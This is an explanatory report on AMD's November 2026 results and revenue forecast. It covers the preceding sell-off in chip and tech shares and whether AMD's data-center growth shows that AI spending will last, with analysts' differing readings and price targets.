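# AMD's November 2026 forecast and investors' fears about AI spending

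## AMD, its data-center chips and the fears of autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026 Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chip designer, forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. Analysts had expected a little over $16 billion. AMD also reported record data-center sales, nearly double those of a year earlier, according to Reuters' *AMD forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates as data-center growth accelerates* (2026). Its shares were up more than 7% that evening, according to MarketWatch's *Here's why AMD's stock is rising* (2026). Two days later the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks the shares of large US-listed chip companies, fell 12%. It was the index's worst sell-off since 2020, Moadel (2026) reported in *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound*.

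### What AMD sells

AMD designs chips and pays contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. It reports its results in three segments. The data-center segment, which sells server processors and AI accelerators, brought in about 63% of third-quarter revenue, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026). The client and gaming segment covers graphics cards, game-console chips and Ryzen processors for personal computers. The embedded segment sells chips for other equipment, such as cars and network gear. AMD competes mainly with Intel in processors and with Nvidia in AI accelerators, a market Nvidia dominates.

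AMD sells its data-center chips to cloud companies and AI developers. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Meta has agreed on plans with AMD to install up to six gigawatts of AMD accelerators, and the AI developer Anthropic up to two, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Forecasts 41% Revenue Growth as Investors Weigh AI Financing Costs* (2026). Buyers measure these installations in electric power because power often limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Oracle's cloud business planned to start with 50,000 accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, Zacks reported. Most of the planned chips have yet to be installed. Installation of Anthropic's first gigawatt, for example, is due to start in the first half of 2027.

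When someone types a question to a chatbot, the question goes to a server. A server CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the machine, checks the account, puts the request in a queue and splits the text into tokens, the fragments of words that a language model works on. AMD's server CPUs are called EPYC. The fifth generation is Turin, and AMD was increasing production of the sixth, Venice, in late 2026.

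The CPU then passes the tokens to an AI accelerator, a chip designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, the accelerator multiplies the tokens, converted to numbers, by these weights, layer after layer. It can process the whole question at once, but it produces the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token. The speed of the memory therefore matters about as much as the speed of the arithmetic. This is why accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, an expensive type that was in short supply in 2026. AMD's accelerators are the Instinct GPUs (graphics processing units, originally used to draw images on screens), and the newest is the MI455X, part of the MI450 series.

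Large models do not fit on one accelerator, which has a few hundred gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs a terabyte. Operators spread such a model over many accelerators, which have to exchange partial results at every layer, and slow links would leave expensive chips idle. The industry addresses this with rack-scale systems, which are full cabinets of accelerators, CPUs and networking that customers buy as one machine. AMD's first is Helios, which combines MI450-series accelerators with Venice CPUs and AMD's own Pensando networking chips. Meta was testing the initial systems in early November, Reuters reported.

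Once the answer is complete, the CPU turns the tokens back into text and sends it off. This takes little work for a simple question. The CPUs have more to do when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, because each time the agent runs a program, queries a database or opens a web page, it relies on ordinary software that runs on CPUs. Wheatley's *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (2026) attributes AMD's strong quarter to agents. Intel's shares had already nearly quadrupled between January and late June on demand for the CPUs behind agents, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026).

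### Four terms from the accounts

Guidance is a company's own forecast of its coming results, usually a midpoint with a range around it. With its first-quarter results, for instance, AMD (2026) forecast second-quarter revenue of $11.2 billion, plus or minus $300 million. In August AMD (2026) reported revenue of $11.5 billion, at the top of that range. Managers have good reason to pick a number they can beat, and investors know it. Share prices therefore tend to respond to the gap between guidance and the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts. The consensus varies slightly by data provider. For AMD's fourth quarter, LSEG had $16.23 billion and FactSet had $16.3 billion.

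Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold. AMD's was 54% in the second quarter, or 56% on the "adjusted" basis that analysts mostly use, which leaves out items such as the cost of paying staff in shares.

Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its operations minus its capital spending, the money it puts into long-lived assets such as data centers and the chips in them. A profitable company can have negative free cash flow. Accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years it is used, so only part of it reduces this year's profit, but the company pays the builder and the chip supplier when their bills arrive. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares.

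### What investors were afraid of

Investors fear that the buyers of AI hardware will earn too little from it and are borrowing too much to pay for it, and that they will therefore cut their orders.

Investors voiced all of these fears in the last days of October. Dan Coatsworth of the British investment platform AJ Bell told McKeever that companies were spending huge sums "without a clear road map for when, or whether" the investments would pay off (*Tech Stocks Sell Off as Amazon and Intel Earnings Spook Investors*, 2026). AP's *The sell-off for tech stocks worsens and drowns out strength elsewhere* (2026) reported worries that high interest rates might slow the building of data centers. TechSpot attributed Nvidia's fall of about 12% from its peak mostly to fear that its biggest customers would have to scale back spending in 2027.

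Only a cut in orders would directly reduce AMD's revenue, and poor returns on AI spending need not lead to one, at least not soon. A hyperscaler that earns little on its accelerators can keep buying them for years if it has cash or willing lenders, and AMD still records the sales. A company with profitable data centers, meanwhile, may have to stop building because borrowing has become too expensive. AMD's shares can therefore fall on news about interest rates, even when there is no new information about whether AI is profitable.

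Investors' fourth worry was the price of AMD's shares. Before the November results, the shares traded at about 190 times the company's earnings over the previous year, compared with 41 times for Nvidia, according to *AMD Fell 16% in a Month Before Earnings* (Jadeja, 2026). Investors who pay that much are counting on many years of fast growth. If they become slightly less sure about the later years, the shares can fall a long way even if no customer cancels an order.

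### The sell-off of October

The Nasdaq, the American index with the most technology shares, peaked on 6 October. AMD's first heavy fall recorded that month came on 22 October, when its shares lost 8.1% and the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.6%. EconoTimes, citing the Associated Press, attributed the fall to the cost of borrowing for data centers and chips and to the high prices of AI-related shares.

The day before, Meta had given investors a reason to worry about financing. It told the US securities regulator on 21 October that it expected to need capital for its AI plans, and on 26 October it filed papers to sell $22.5 billion of ordinary shares, along with preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones. The whole program could reach $95 billion, according to Dow Jones' *Semiconductor Stocks Fall as Intel Earnings Trigger Broad Tech Selloff* (2026). Meta's free cash flow had also turned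 negative for the first time since the company went public, at minus $2.1 billion, though analysts had projected minus $9.4 billion. Meta had long paid for its own growth and was now asking investors for cash. It would not have to repay the money, but existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

Alphabet, Google's parent, reported on 28 October that spending on AI infrastructure had pushed its free cash flow to minus $9.07 billion. Growth in search revenue had also slowed because, the company said, searches answered by AI bring in less money. The slowdown bears on returns more directly than any other news that month, since AI was reducing a hyperscaler's income as well as using its capital. The shares fell nearly 13% the next day, the worst day in their history, erasing about $500 billion of market value.

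Amazon and Intel followed that evening. Amazon's revenue and profit missed analysts' estimates, and its free cash flow over twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, but it kept its plan to spend about $220 billion on long-lived assets in 2026. Intel's fourth-quarter guidance was $15 billion to $16 billion, below the consensus of about $17 billion. On 30 October Intel's shares closed down almost 29% at $65.76, their worst day since July 1974. The fall erased about $140 billion of market value, according to MarketWatch. AMD opened nearly 10% lower the same morning. CBS News' *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points* quoted a note by Adam Crisafulli of the research firm Vital Knowledge, who called it "one of the worst tech earnings seasons in memory".

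Estimates of the total loss depend on the starting date and are largest when counted from the market's peak. Coatsworth put the Nasdaq's loss since its peak on 6 October at around $3 trillion, assuming shares would open at the levels implied by futures. EconoTimes' *AI Spending Concerns Push U.S. Tech Stocks Lower After Earnings Reports* (2026) cites the Guardian's estimate of about $2 trillion since 1 October.

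AMD's shares fell in the month before its results, by 16% according to the headline of Jadeja's article and 19% according to its text. They were about 25% below their highest price of the past year but had still more than doubled since January.

### Weak PC sales and doubts about AI

Intel's bad news was in personal computers, and its results don't support treating its fall as part of the same story, as most news coverage did. Its data-center revenue had grown nearly 80% in a year, to $7.3 billion, and its quarterly earnings beat the consensus. But Intel expected the industry's PC shipments to drop about 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027. It expected its own PC-chip revenue to fall by more than 20% in a single quarter, according to *英特尔盘中暴跌 30% ，市值蒸发近万亿人民币* (李, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

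An explosion at Intel's plant in Israel in October killed two workers, stopped production there and worsened the company's forecast. 李 puts the expected loss at about $600 million of revenue over two quarters. Spread evenly, that is $300 million a quarter, or about a fifth of the roughly $1.5 billion gap between the midpoint of Intel's guidance and the consensus. That part of the shortfall is unrelated to demand for AI.

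Weak PC sales were in one sense a side effect of heavy AI spending. AI data centers were buying so much of the world's memory that laptops and desktops had become much more expensive, and fewer people bought them. An investor who sold Intel because of weak PC sales was not necessarily betting that AI spending would stop.

Share prices on the morning of 30 October roughly fit this division. Before the market opened, Dell, a large PC maker, was down 13%, AMD was down 10%, and Nvidia, which depends most on AI, was down 3%, according to the headline of Moadel (2026), *Intel Plunges 25% as Weak Outlook and PC Slump Overshadow Earnings Beat*. This ordering is only suggestive, because Dell also sells AI servers and Amazon reported its results the same evening as Intel. Weakness in PCs also doesn't easily explain why SK Hynix, a Korean maker of the memory that AI data centers were buying up, fell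 at least 7% that day.

PC chips made up a little over a fifth of AMD's revenue, so a PC slump was bound to hurt it somewhat. But Jadeja reports that AMD's shares fell 19.2% over the month before its results and only 4.4% in the last week of that month, when Intel reported. About four-fifths of the fall therefore came before Intel published its forecast, when investors worried mainly about borrowing costs and share valuations.

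## What AMD reported and forecast on 3 November 2026

On the evening of 3 November, AMD published its results for the three months to 26 September and its revenue forecast for the fourth quarter. Lisa Su, the company's chair and chief executive, told analysts on a call how fast AMD expects to grow in 2027. Third-quarter revenue, data-center sales and earnings per share exceeded consensus forecasts, but the client and gaming segment fell short.

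| | Third quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2025 | Change | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.38 billion | $9.25 billion | +45% | $13.09 billion |
| Data-center revenue | $8.55 billion | $4.3 billion | +97% | $8.20 billion |
| Data-center operating income | $2.88 billion | $1.07 billion | +168% | – |
| Client and gaming revenue | $3.72 billion | $4.0 billion | −8% | $3.79 billion |
| Embedded revenue | $1.11 billion | $0.9 billion | +29% | – |
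| Adjusted earnings per share | $2.09 | $1.20 | +74% | $1.95 |

The consensus figures are LSEG's, as reported by Reuters. *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item from 财经网, gives slightly different averages, including $1.97 for earnings per share. The three segments' year-earlier revenues are approximate because they are calculated from the latest revenues and the reported growth rates.

Data centers accounted for all of AMD's growth over the year. Their revenue rose by about $4.2 billion and the company's total by $4.1 billion, so revenue from the rest of AMD fell slightly. Data centers were also the reason AMD beat analysts' forecasts. Their sales exceeded the consensus by about $350 million, while total revenue exceeded it by $290 million.

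Profit in the data center segment grew faster than sales. Operating income, which is revenue minus the segment's own running costs, rose from 25% of revenue a year earlier to about 34%, according to Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. The segment now accounts for about three-quarters of the combined operating income of AMD's three segments.

AMD as a whole had net income of $2.43 billion, or $1.46 a share, under standard US accounting rules. Adjusted net income, the measure analysts forecast, was $3.47 billion. It excludes the cost of staff shares, the gradual write-down of acquired technology, and a $1.1 billion change in the value of customers' warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a set price once stated conditions are met. Blackwood advises using both measures together because the warrants make it harder to compare AMD's operating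 performance with its final profit.

### Comparison with the second quarter

Year-on-year growth in data-center revenue slowed from 107% in the second quarter to 97% in the third, but quarter-on-quarter growth sped up. Revenue rose 27% from the second quarter to the third, and Su told analysts that quarter-on-quarter growth had increased in every quarter of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call.

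The annual growth rate fell because the year-earlier quarter was stronger. In the second quarter of 2025, US export controls restricted sales of the MI308, an AMD accelerator for data centers, and data-center revenue was only about $3.2 billion. Revenue was a third higher in the third quarter of 2025, which makes that quarter a fairer basis for comparison, although AMD (2025) still recorded no revenue from MI308 shipments to China.

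The export controls distort the profit comparison even more. AMD took a charge of $800 million in the second quarter of 2025, mainly for inventory. This made adjusted operating income very low that quarter and inflated its growth a year later to 245%. Adjusted operating income grew by 75% in the third quarter of 2026, when the year-earlier figure included no such charge.

### The forecast for the fourth quarter

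AMD expects fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, or $16.49 billion to $17.51 billion. Even the low end is about $260 million above LSEG's consensus figure and $190 million above FactSet's. It is also above the top of Intel's forecast, $16 billion. AMD would outsell Intel in a quarter for the first time (Dina, 2026, *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time*).

At the midpoint of AMD's forecast, revenue would be 66% higher than a year earlier and 27% higher than in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the results. The midpoint is 4.7% above LSEG's consensus, a larger surprise than third-quarter revenue, which beat the consensus by 2.2%.

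AMD may also be forecasting cautiously. Its revenue was about 3% above the midpoint of its guidance in both the second and third quarters. Beating the midpoint by that much again would put fourth-quarter revenue at about $17.5 billion, the top of the range. Two quarters are not much to extrapolate from, though, and AMD has widened its range from $300 million either side of the midpoint to $510 million. The range is also wider as a percentage of the midpoint, perhaps because it is harder to predict how quickly AMD can ship products that have just entered production.

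The forecast for gross margin was slightly disappointing. AMD expects an adjusted margin of about 55%, down from 56% in the third quarter and a little below the 55.27% that analysts had expected. Gross profit should rise all the same, because AMD would earn the lower margin on much more revenue:

- In the third quarter, 56% of $13.38 billion was about $7.5 billion.
- In the fourth quarter, 55% of $17 billion would be about $9.35 billion, an increase of 25%.

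Analysts' average estimates for revenue and margin implied a gross profit of about $9 billion. AMD's forecast implies almost $400 million more, despite the lower margin.

AMD also expects adjusted operating expenses, such as research and administration, of about $3.75 billion. Subtracting them from gross profit leaves about $5.6 billion of adjusted operating income, or 33% of revenue, up from $3.9 billion and 29% in the third quarter. AMD's operating margin can rise even as its gross margin falls if its operating expenses grow more slowly than its sales.

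The lower margin suggests that the new sales are less profitable than the existing ones. On these figures, an extra $3.6 billion of revenue brings in about $1.9 billion of extra gross profit, or 51 cents per extra dollar. AMD rounds its margins to whole percentages, so the true number could be from 47 to 56 cents. The likely reason is a shift towards accelerators, since 东方财富网 reports that AMD expects its data-center AI business to overtake server CPUs in revenue during the quarter.

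### What the forecast implies for data centers

The $17 billion forecast is for the whole company. The data-center share has to be inferred, and it depends on revenue from the other two segments, which together brought in $4.83 billion in the third quarter. If their revenue stays flat, data-center revenue has to reach about $12.2 billion to meet the forecast, an increase of 42% in a single quarter. If their revenue falls by 10%, data-center revenue has to reach about $12.7 billion, an increase of 48%.

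AMD's PC-chip revenue could plausibly fall. A 20% drop, smaller than the one Intel expects in its own PC-chip revenue, would imply AMD data-center sales of about $12.8 billion if everything else stayed the same. Growth in the embedded segment, where revenue rose almost 14% between the second and third quarters, could offset part of that drop.

If AMD landed at the bottom of its range and sales elsewhere were flat, data-center revenue would be about $11.7 billion, up 36%. All of these estimates imply growth well above the third quarter's 27%, which fits Su's statement on the call that data-center growth would speed up again. In the flat case, the segment would add about $3.6 billion of quarterly revenue in three months, more than its entire revenue in the second quarter of 2025.

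### The target for 2027

Su told analysts that in 2027 "the overall company will grow greater than 80 percent", according to Dina. 东方财富网 describes this as more than double AMD's previous long-term growth target.

The target is a percentage increase over 2026 revenue, and the year had not yet ended, so its size in dollars depends on the fourth-quarter forecast. AMD's revenue was $10.25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.54 billion in the second and $13.38 billion in the third. Adding $17 billion for the fourth brings the year to about $52 billion. Growth of 80% would take revenue to about $94 billion in 2027. Using either end of the fourth-quarter forecast range changes the 2027 figure by about $1 billion.

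AMD's revenue in 2025 was $34.6 billion (AMD, 2026). Revenue would thus grow by about 51% (about $18 billion) in 2026 and by more than 80% (at least $42 billion) in 2027.

This increase is smaller than it looks, because AMD would start 2027 with much higher sales than it had for most of 2026. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, the 2027 total would be $68 billion, 30% more than in 2026. To reach $94 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 13% in each quarter of 2027, ending at around $28 billion. AMD grew at that rate in the second quarter of 2026 and faster in the third, but it would have to sustain that rate for four quarters in a row, with a larger dollar increase each time.

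Nearly all of the increase would have to come from data centers. Su expects them to bring in more than 80% of revenue in 2027, or at least $75 billion of the $94 billion. The other segments could then contribute at most $19 billion, or about $4.7 billion a quarter, slightly less than they do now. AMD can meet the target without any growth in PCs, consoles or embedded chips, but those businesses could do little to offset a cut in data-center orders.

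Su had become more optimistic since August, when AMD expected server CPU revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027 and total data-center revenue to more than double. In November, the company expected server CPU revenue to double and its data-center AI business to grow faster than it had projected in August. Su attributed the change to customers' larger deployment plans and to additional supply.

### Games and PCs

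Gaming revenue was $773 million, 40% less than a year earlier. The main cause was lower sales of the chips AMD designs for game consoles, which Su said was normal for the current stage of the console cycle. Revenue from gaming graphics cards also fell. Most of the decline happened before the third quarter, as gaming revenue was already down to $779 million in the second.

AMD's revenue from PC chips grew 7% year over year in the third quarter, to $2.95 billion, after growing 23% in the second quarter. Su said that PC sales to final buyers slowed late in the third quarter because component prices rose. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that AMD is planning for industry-wide PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, which is close to Intel's forecast of a 10% drop. AMD expects to do better than the market, partly by selling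 more to businesses, which Su considers less price-sensitive than consumers.

AMD is responding by shipping only as many PC chips as it thinks its customers can sell. This keeps unsold stock from building up at PC makers and shops, where it would reduce later orders, but it also lowers AMD's revenue immediately.

The client and gaming segment's operating income fell 34% to $573 million as revenue fell 8%. Its operating margin was about 15%, down from 21% a year earlier. Still, the PC slump is small compared with AMD's plans for data centers. At the third quarter's pace, PC chips bring in nearly $12 billion a year. A 15% drop would reduce that by about $1.8 billion, while AMD's target for 2027 requires at least $42 billion of additional revenue.

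### Free cash flow

Dina reports that AMD's free cash flow fell by almost two-thirds over the year, to about 4% of revenue, or roughly half a billion dollars. The comparison is demanding because free cash flow had reached a record in the third quarter of 2025. But AMD set another record as recently as the first quarter of 2026, and its adjusted net income grew by 77% over the same year that free cash flow fell.

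Inventory is the most likely explanation. AMD has to pay for wafers, memory and packaging well before a customer pays for the finished system. It records unsold goods as an asset at cost, so the spending reduces cash when AMD pays its suppliers but reduces profit only when AMD sells the goods.

AMD's inventory had risen to $11.5 billion, mainly to supply data-center customers, according to 东方财富网, which expects inventory growth and capital spending to keep using cash. AMD's investments in its customers' shares cannot explain the drop in free cash flow, because that measure excludes such purchases. The company was not short of money, with about $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

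The inventory is large but in proportion to the forecast. At a gross margin of 55%, the goods behind $17 billion of quarterly sales would cost AMD about $7.7 billion, so it holds enough for about a quarter and a half at that rate. AMD should recover much of the missing cash if customers take delivery on schedule and pay, but if they postpone their orders, it will be left with chips that lose value as newer ones appear. The $800 million charge in 2025 shows how much AMD can lose on unsold accelerators, although export controls caused that loss rather than weak demand.

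## What the forecast is taken to show about AI spending

News coverage mostly treated AMD's forecast as evidence about AI spending in general. According to 东方财富网's *AMD营收展望超预期 盘后涨超7%* (2026), a short Chinese news item, the forecast was a further sign that the spending would last and might calm investors who feared a bubble.

The same figures are also consistent with other conclusions. Someone who doubts that AI spending is profitable can accept every number AMD published, because a supplier's sales don't show whether its customers make money. Some chip analysts saw the forecast mainly as news about AMD, which is taking business from Intel and has just launched a new product.

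### Demand is real and will last

People who found the forecast reassuring reason roughly as follows:

1. AMD's data-center sales are growing fast, and AMD expects them to grow faster still.
2. They are growing because people and companies use AI more, especially agents.
3. This use has only just begun and will grow for years.
4. Customers will therefore keep buying, and investors are wrong to fear a sudden cut in orders.

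Lisa Su made most of this case on the 3 November call. She said of agents that "adoption is just starting", Wheatley reports. Kovar reports that she called them "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud" and said server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled in a year. AMD had earlier forecast growth of more than 80%. As a sign of how quickly people take up agents, she cited Meta's Muse, which more than 10 million people activated in its first six weeks, 东方财富网 reports.

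The forecast implies that data-center revenue will grow even faster than AMD's total revenue. AMD expects its PC-chip revenue to fall by about 23% between the third and fourth quarters, according to 金融界's *大摩上调AMD(AMD.US)目标价至550美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a note by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. If gaming and embedded revenue stay flat, data-center revenue has to rise by about half in one quarter for AMD to reach the forecast $17 billion.

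Two outside commentators found the results encouraging. Jake Behan, head of capital markets at the fund provider Direxion, told MarketWatch that AMD had given the market "a reason to stay with the trade" and that its revenue from AI was "real". Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said the results were a test of the wider AI market as well as AMD and would encourage investors, according to 金融界's *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026). They were talking about investors' confidence and did not claim that AMD's customers were earning a good return.

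The speakers also have commercial interests. Su knows AMD's orders better than any outsider, and US law penalizes executives who knowingly mislead investors, but she was describing demand for her own company's chips. Direxion earns fees on the money investors keep in its funds. Emarketer sells research and has less at stake in chip share prices. Some of the coverage was also generous to AMD. 金融界 found no unpleasant surprise in the company's cash flow, although the same article put free cash flow at $554 million, against an average forecast of $1.97 billion.

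In July, at the launch of Helios, AMD (2026) presented long-range forecasts that extend the argument to 2030. They cover all suppliers' sales, not just AMD's.

| Market | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators for data centers | about $200 billion | about $1.4 trillion | more than 45% |
| Data-center CPUs | about $26 billion | about $220 billion | more than 50% |
| All computing chips, including PCs and embedded | $365 billion | about $2 trillion | about 40% |

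Su told analysts in August that the industry was "in the early innings of a multiyear AI adoption cycle", according to Millward (2026), in *AMD Q2 Earnings*. Millward gives the growth rate for accelerators as more than 55%, but that rate would increase $200 billion to about $1.8 trillion by 2030. The 45% in AMD's slides fits the company's totals better.

These forecasts add little independent support, because they already assume that customers will want the chips and be able to pay for them. Accelerator sales of $1.4 trillion in one year would be more than six times Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, and accelerators are only part of the cost of a data center. AMD also changes its estimates quickly, and may have to lower them as well as raise them. Su said in August that the data-center market was growing "far more rapidly than we projected just six months ago".

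The argument depends most on the assumption that today's use will lead to years of growth that customers can afford. AMD's evidence for growing use is impressive. According to its July slides, monthly token use was 158 times the level of two years earlier. But income would grow more slowly than token use if prices fell, and AMD advertises that the MI455X cuts the cost of a token by up to 18 times compared with its previous accelerator. If prices fell by that factor, selling 158 times as many tokens would bring in about nine times as much money. That would still be rapid growth, but the income would have to cover the cost of the new data centers.

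In a question about 2027, an analyst asked Su whether customers would have the financing and land for roughly three gigawatts of planned AMD installations. In the reply that Kovar quotes, Su said AMD had "good visibility" into land, power and data-center infrastructure, and knew which sites the chips were going to. A skeptic can also point out that this reply does not mention financing, which was investors' biggest worry in October. 东方财富网's summary of the call lists money, electricity and data-center space as limits on how fast the leading customers can expand.

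### A supplier's sales cannot answer the fear

The skeptical argument is short:

1. AMD's revenue is money that its customers spend.
2. Investors fear that the customers will earn too little from what they buy and will eventually have to stop.
3. Customers have to order chips long before they know what the chips will earn, so orders can be strong today even if the investment later fails.

AMD's sales therefore cannot show that the fear is mistaken.

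Dan Coatsworth's complaint about the missing road map expressed the same fear, but he made it before AMD reported. The point about timing comes from a 金融界 article that compares AMD to a seller of shovels in a gold rush. Suppliers of chips, memory and power equipment record revenue while customers are still building, and their orders stay healthy as long as customers don't cut spending. The article treats this as good news for AMD, but it also means a supplier's sales would look strong until shortly before a cut.

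The same article cites JPMorgan's view that additional AI spending will benefit computing suppliers and the rest of the chip supply chain. Skeptics can agree with this view because it doesn't address whether customers will recoup any of their spending.

Of the analysts who responded to the results, Morgan Stanley came closest to the skeptical argument. Investors worry about "circular financing", in which a supplier gives a customer money or shares and the customer buys the supplier's products. AMD's customers hold warrants on its shares, and the bank compared the $1.1 billion accounting charge for them with AMD's quarterly accelerator revenue of about $3.5 billion. 金融界 reports that the bank argued investors should value AMD less highly because of this cost.

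The charge equals almost a third of that revenue, but it could be much smaller in another quarter because it reflects a change in the warrants' value, which rises and falls with AMD's share price, rather than a fixed discount on each chip. Morgan Stanley's objection is also narrower than the general skeptical argument, which would apply even if every customer paid in full from its own savings. The objection concerns only sales that AMD partly pays for with its own shares, which are weaker evidence of demand than cash sales.

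AMD's revenue is by definition its customers' spending, but it is doubtful that investors can learn almost nothing about returns from those customers' orders. Cloud companies order repeatedly, and they can see how fully their machines are used and what their own customers pay. A company losing money on its existing accelerators would have a reason to order fewer, yet Su said that customers had enlarged their plans since August. Growing orders are therefore some evidence that buyers are satisfied with their results so far.

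AMD's orders are fairly good evidence that its customers had not begun to cut back by early November. They are much weaker evidence about whether those customers will profit, because a company may keep ordering out of fear of falling behind a rival or because investors are still willing to fund it. Amazon kept to its spending plan in October despite deeply negative free cash flow.

### The news was mainly about AMD

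AMD's figures are a poor guide to its customers' total spending. The company is taking server-CPU sales from Intel and has begun to sell Helios, so it could have grown quickly even if that spending had been growing slowly.

Dina opened with the comparison to Intel, but Morgan Stanley supports it in the most detail. AMD shipped about 50% more server CPUs in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, while Intel shipped only 4% more, according to 金融界's summary of the bank's note. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to account for slightly more than 60% of the two companies' combined increase in shipments in 2027. The bank found it striking that Intel is losing share during a chip shortage, when owning factories should be an advantage. It does not expect Intel to have a competitive product before the second half of 2028.

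Morgan Stanley's revised forecasts fit this explanation. After the results, the bank raised its estimate of AMD's 2027 revenue by $9.8 billion, to $98.9 billion, but its estimate for accelerators by just $0.5 billion, to $40 billion. The headlines were about AI, but since the outlook for PCs had worsened, most of the increase must have come from server CPUs, where AMD is gaining on Intel.

AMD also has a small enough share of the accelerator market to grow quickly even if total spending on accelerators grows slowly. At $3.5 billion a quarter, its accelerators bring in $14 billion a year, while AMD estimates that the whole market was about $200 billion in 2025. If the market had stopped growing that year, AMD could still reach $40 billion a year by winning a fifth of it, though that would be a very large gain, mostly from Nvidia.

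The argument depends on the claim that AMD is growing at its rivals' expense, and Intel's results are a good reason to doubt it. Intel's data-center revenue had grown nearly 80% in a year, so AMD can't have got most of its growth by taking sales from Intel. The shipment figures complicate this objection because they suggest that much of Intel's growth came from charging more per chip. The comparison is rough, since the shipments cover three quarters and Intel's data-center business includes more than server CPUs. Even so, if Intel can charge much more for its chips while losing market share, buyers probably want more chips than suppliers can make.

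AMD's figures show a similar pattern. Its server-CPU revenue rose by about 90% over those three quarters while its shipments rose by about 50%, so average revenue per chip rose by about 27%. Some of that increase may have come from AMD selling more powerful chips rather than charging more for the same ones.

### Analysts' ratings and price targets

A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share should be worth, usually in a year's time. A rating is advice on whether to own the share, often relative to others in the same industry. HSBC raised its target for AMD to $540 but kept a cautious rating, according to *AMD trotzt der PC-Flaute* (2026), a German article that said server chips had rescued AMD's outlook from the PC slump. *JEFFERIES stuft AMD auf 'Buy'* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies kept its "Buy" rating and $650 target. Rick Schafer of Oppenheimer upgraded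 the shares the following week, according to EconoTimes' *Oppenheimer Upgrades AMD to Outperform, Sets $600 Price Target* (2026).

| Firm | Reported on | Rating | Price target | Compared with the 3 November close ($483.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | 4 November | Cautious | $540, raised | +12% |
| Jefferies | 4 November | Buy | $650, unchanged | +34% |
| Morgan Stanley | 5 November | Equal weight | $550, raised from $510 | +14% |
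| Oppenheimer | 9 November | Outperform, raised from Perform | $600 | +24% |

An equal-weight rating means that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to do about as well as the other shares it follows. The bank's revenue estimate for 2027 implies growth of about 90%, more than the 80% that AMD has set as a minimum, but it is worried about the shares' valuation. Its target price is about 20 times the earnings it expects in 2028, whereas Nvidia trades at about 10 times. Morgan Stanley expects accelerators, the market Nvidia leads, to bring in more than 40% of AMD's revenue by 2028, and considers the difference in valuation too wide. It also doubts that AMD's server CPUs, even with revenue doubling, will outgrow rival processors based on Arm designs.

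The bank is far from certain about this. It values the shares at $750 if things go well and $300 if they go badly, which is 38% below their closing price before the results.

Schafer is more optimistic and forecasts that AMD's data-center revenue will grow 135% in 2027. Based on AMD's likely 2026 total, revenue would reach about $79 billion, only slightly more than the $75 billion implied by the company's own targets. The cautious and enthusiastic analysts therefore disagree more about what AMD's profits are worth than about how many chips it will sell.

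Analysts had also expected most of this growth before AMD reported. According to MarketWatch, analysts followed by FactSet predicted that revenue would grow about 77% in 2027, which meant roughly $91 billion on the estimates of the time. AMD's target implies about $94 billion, or 4% more. The higher figure was good news for shareholders but gave investors little new information about whether AI spending can last.

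### Where the three readings part

The source of AMD's growth is the easiest point to investigate, because rivals publish their sales too. But the same sale can reflect both more AI use and a gain from Intel, as when a cloud company buys AMD processors instead of Intel's to run agents. AMD already claimed 46% of server-CPU revenue in its July slides, so it has less left to win from Intel than it once had. As its share rises, its growth will depend more on how fast the whole market grows.

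People also disagree about how well sales that AMD helps to pay for show demand. Wheatley reports that AMD has invested $1 billion in Meta and committed $5 billion to Anthropic, and that both companies are buying its accelerators. Such sales are good evidence of demand if customers would have bought the same chips without AMD's help, but they partly reflect AMD's own spending if the help persuaded customers to buy.

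Skeptics mainly question whether the buyers earn enough from the equipment, and AMD's accounts don't show this. It depends on what cloud companies and AI developers charge, how much of their capacity they use and how long the equipment lasts. The view that demand will last depends on buyers eventually earning enough, but the view that the news was mainly about AMD does not, at least for a few quarters.

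On the evening of 3 November, MarketWatch reported that shares in Arm had risen more than 4%, and those in Intel and Nvidia about 2% each. Investors who believed that AMD was simply taking sales from Intel would have had no reason to buy Intel shares, so the rises look more like relief about AI spending. Strong results published that evening by the server maker Super Micro may also have contributed.

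Good results do not reliably lift AMD's shares. In August the company beat forecasts for revenue and earnings and gave strong guidance, but its shares came under pressure because it planned more capital spending than investors had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). Skeptics can point to the 12% fall in chip shares on 5 November as a sign that any relief was brief, although investors may have sold that day for reasons unrelated to AMD. Share prices reflect investors' beliefs about AI spending, which can be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

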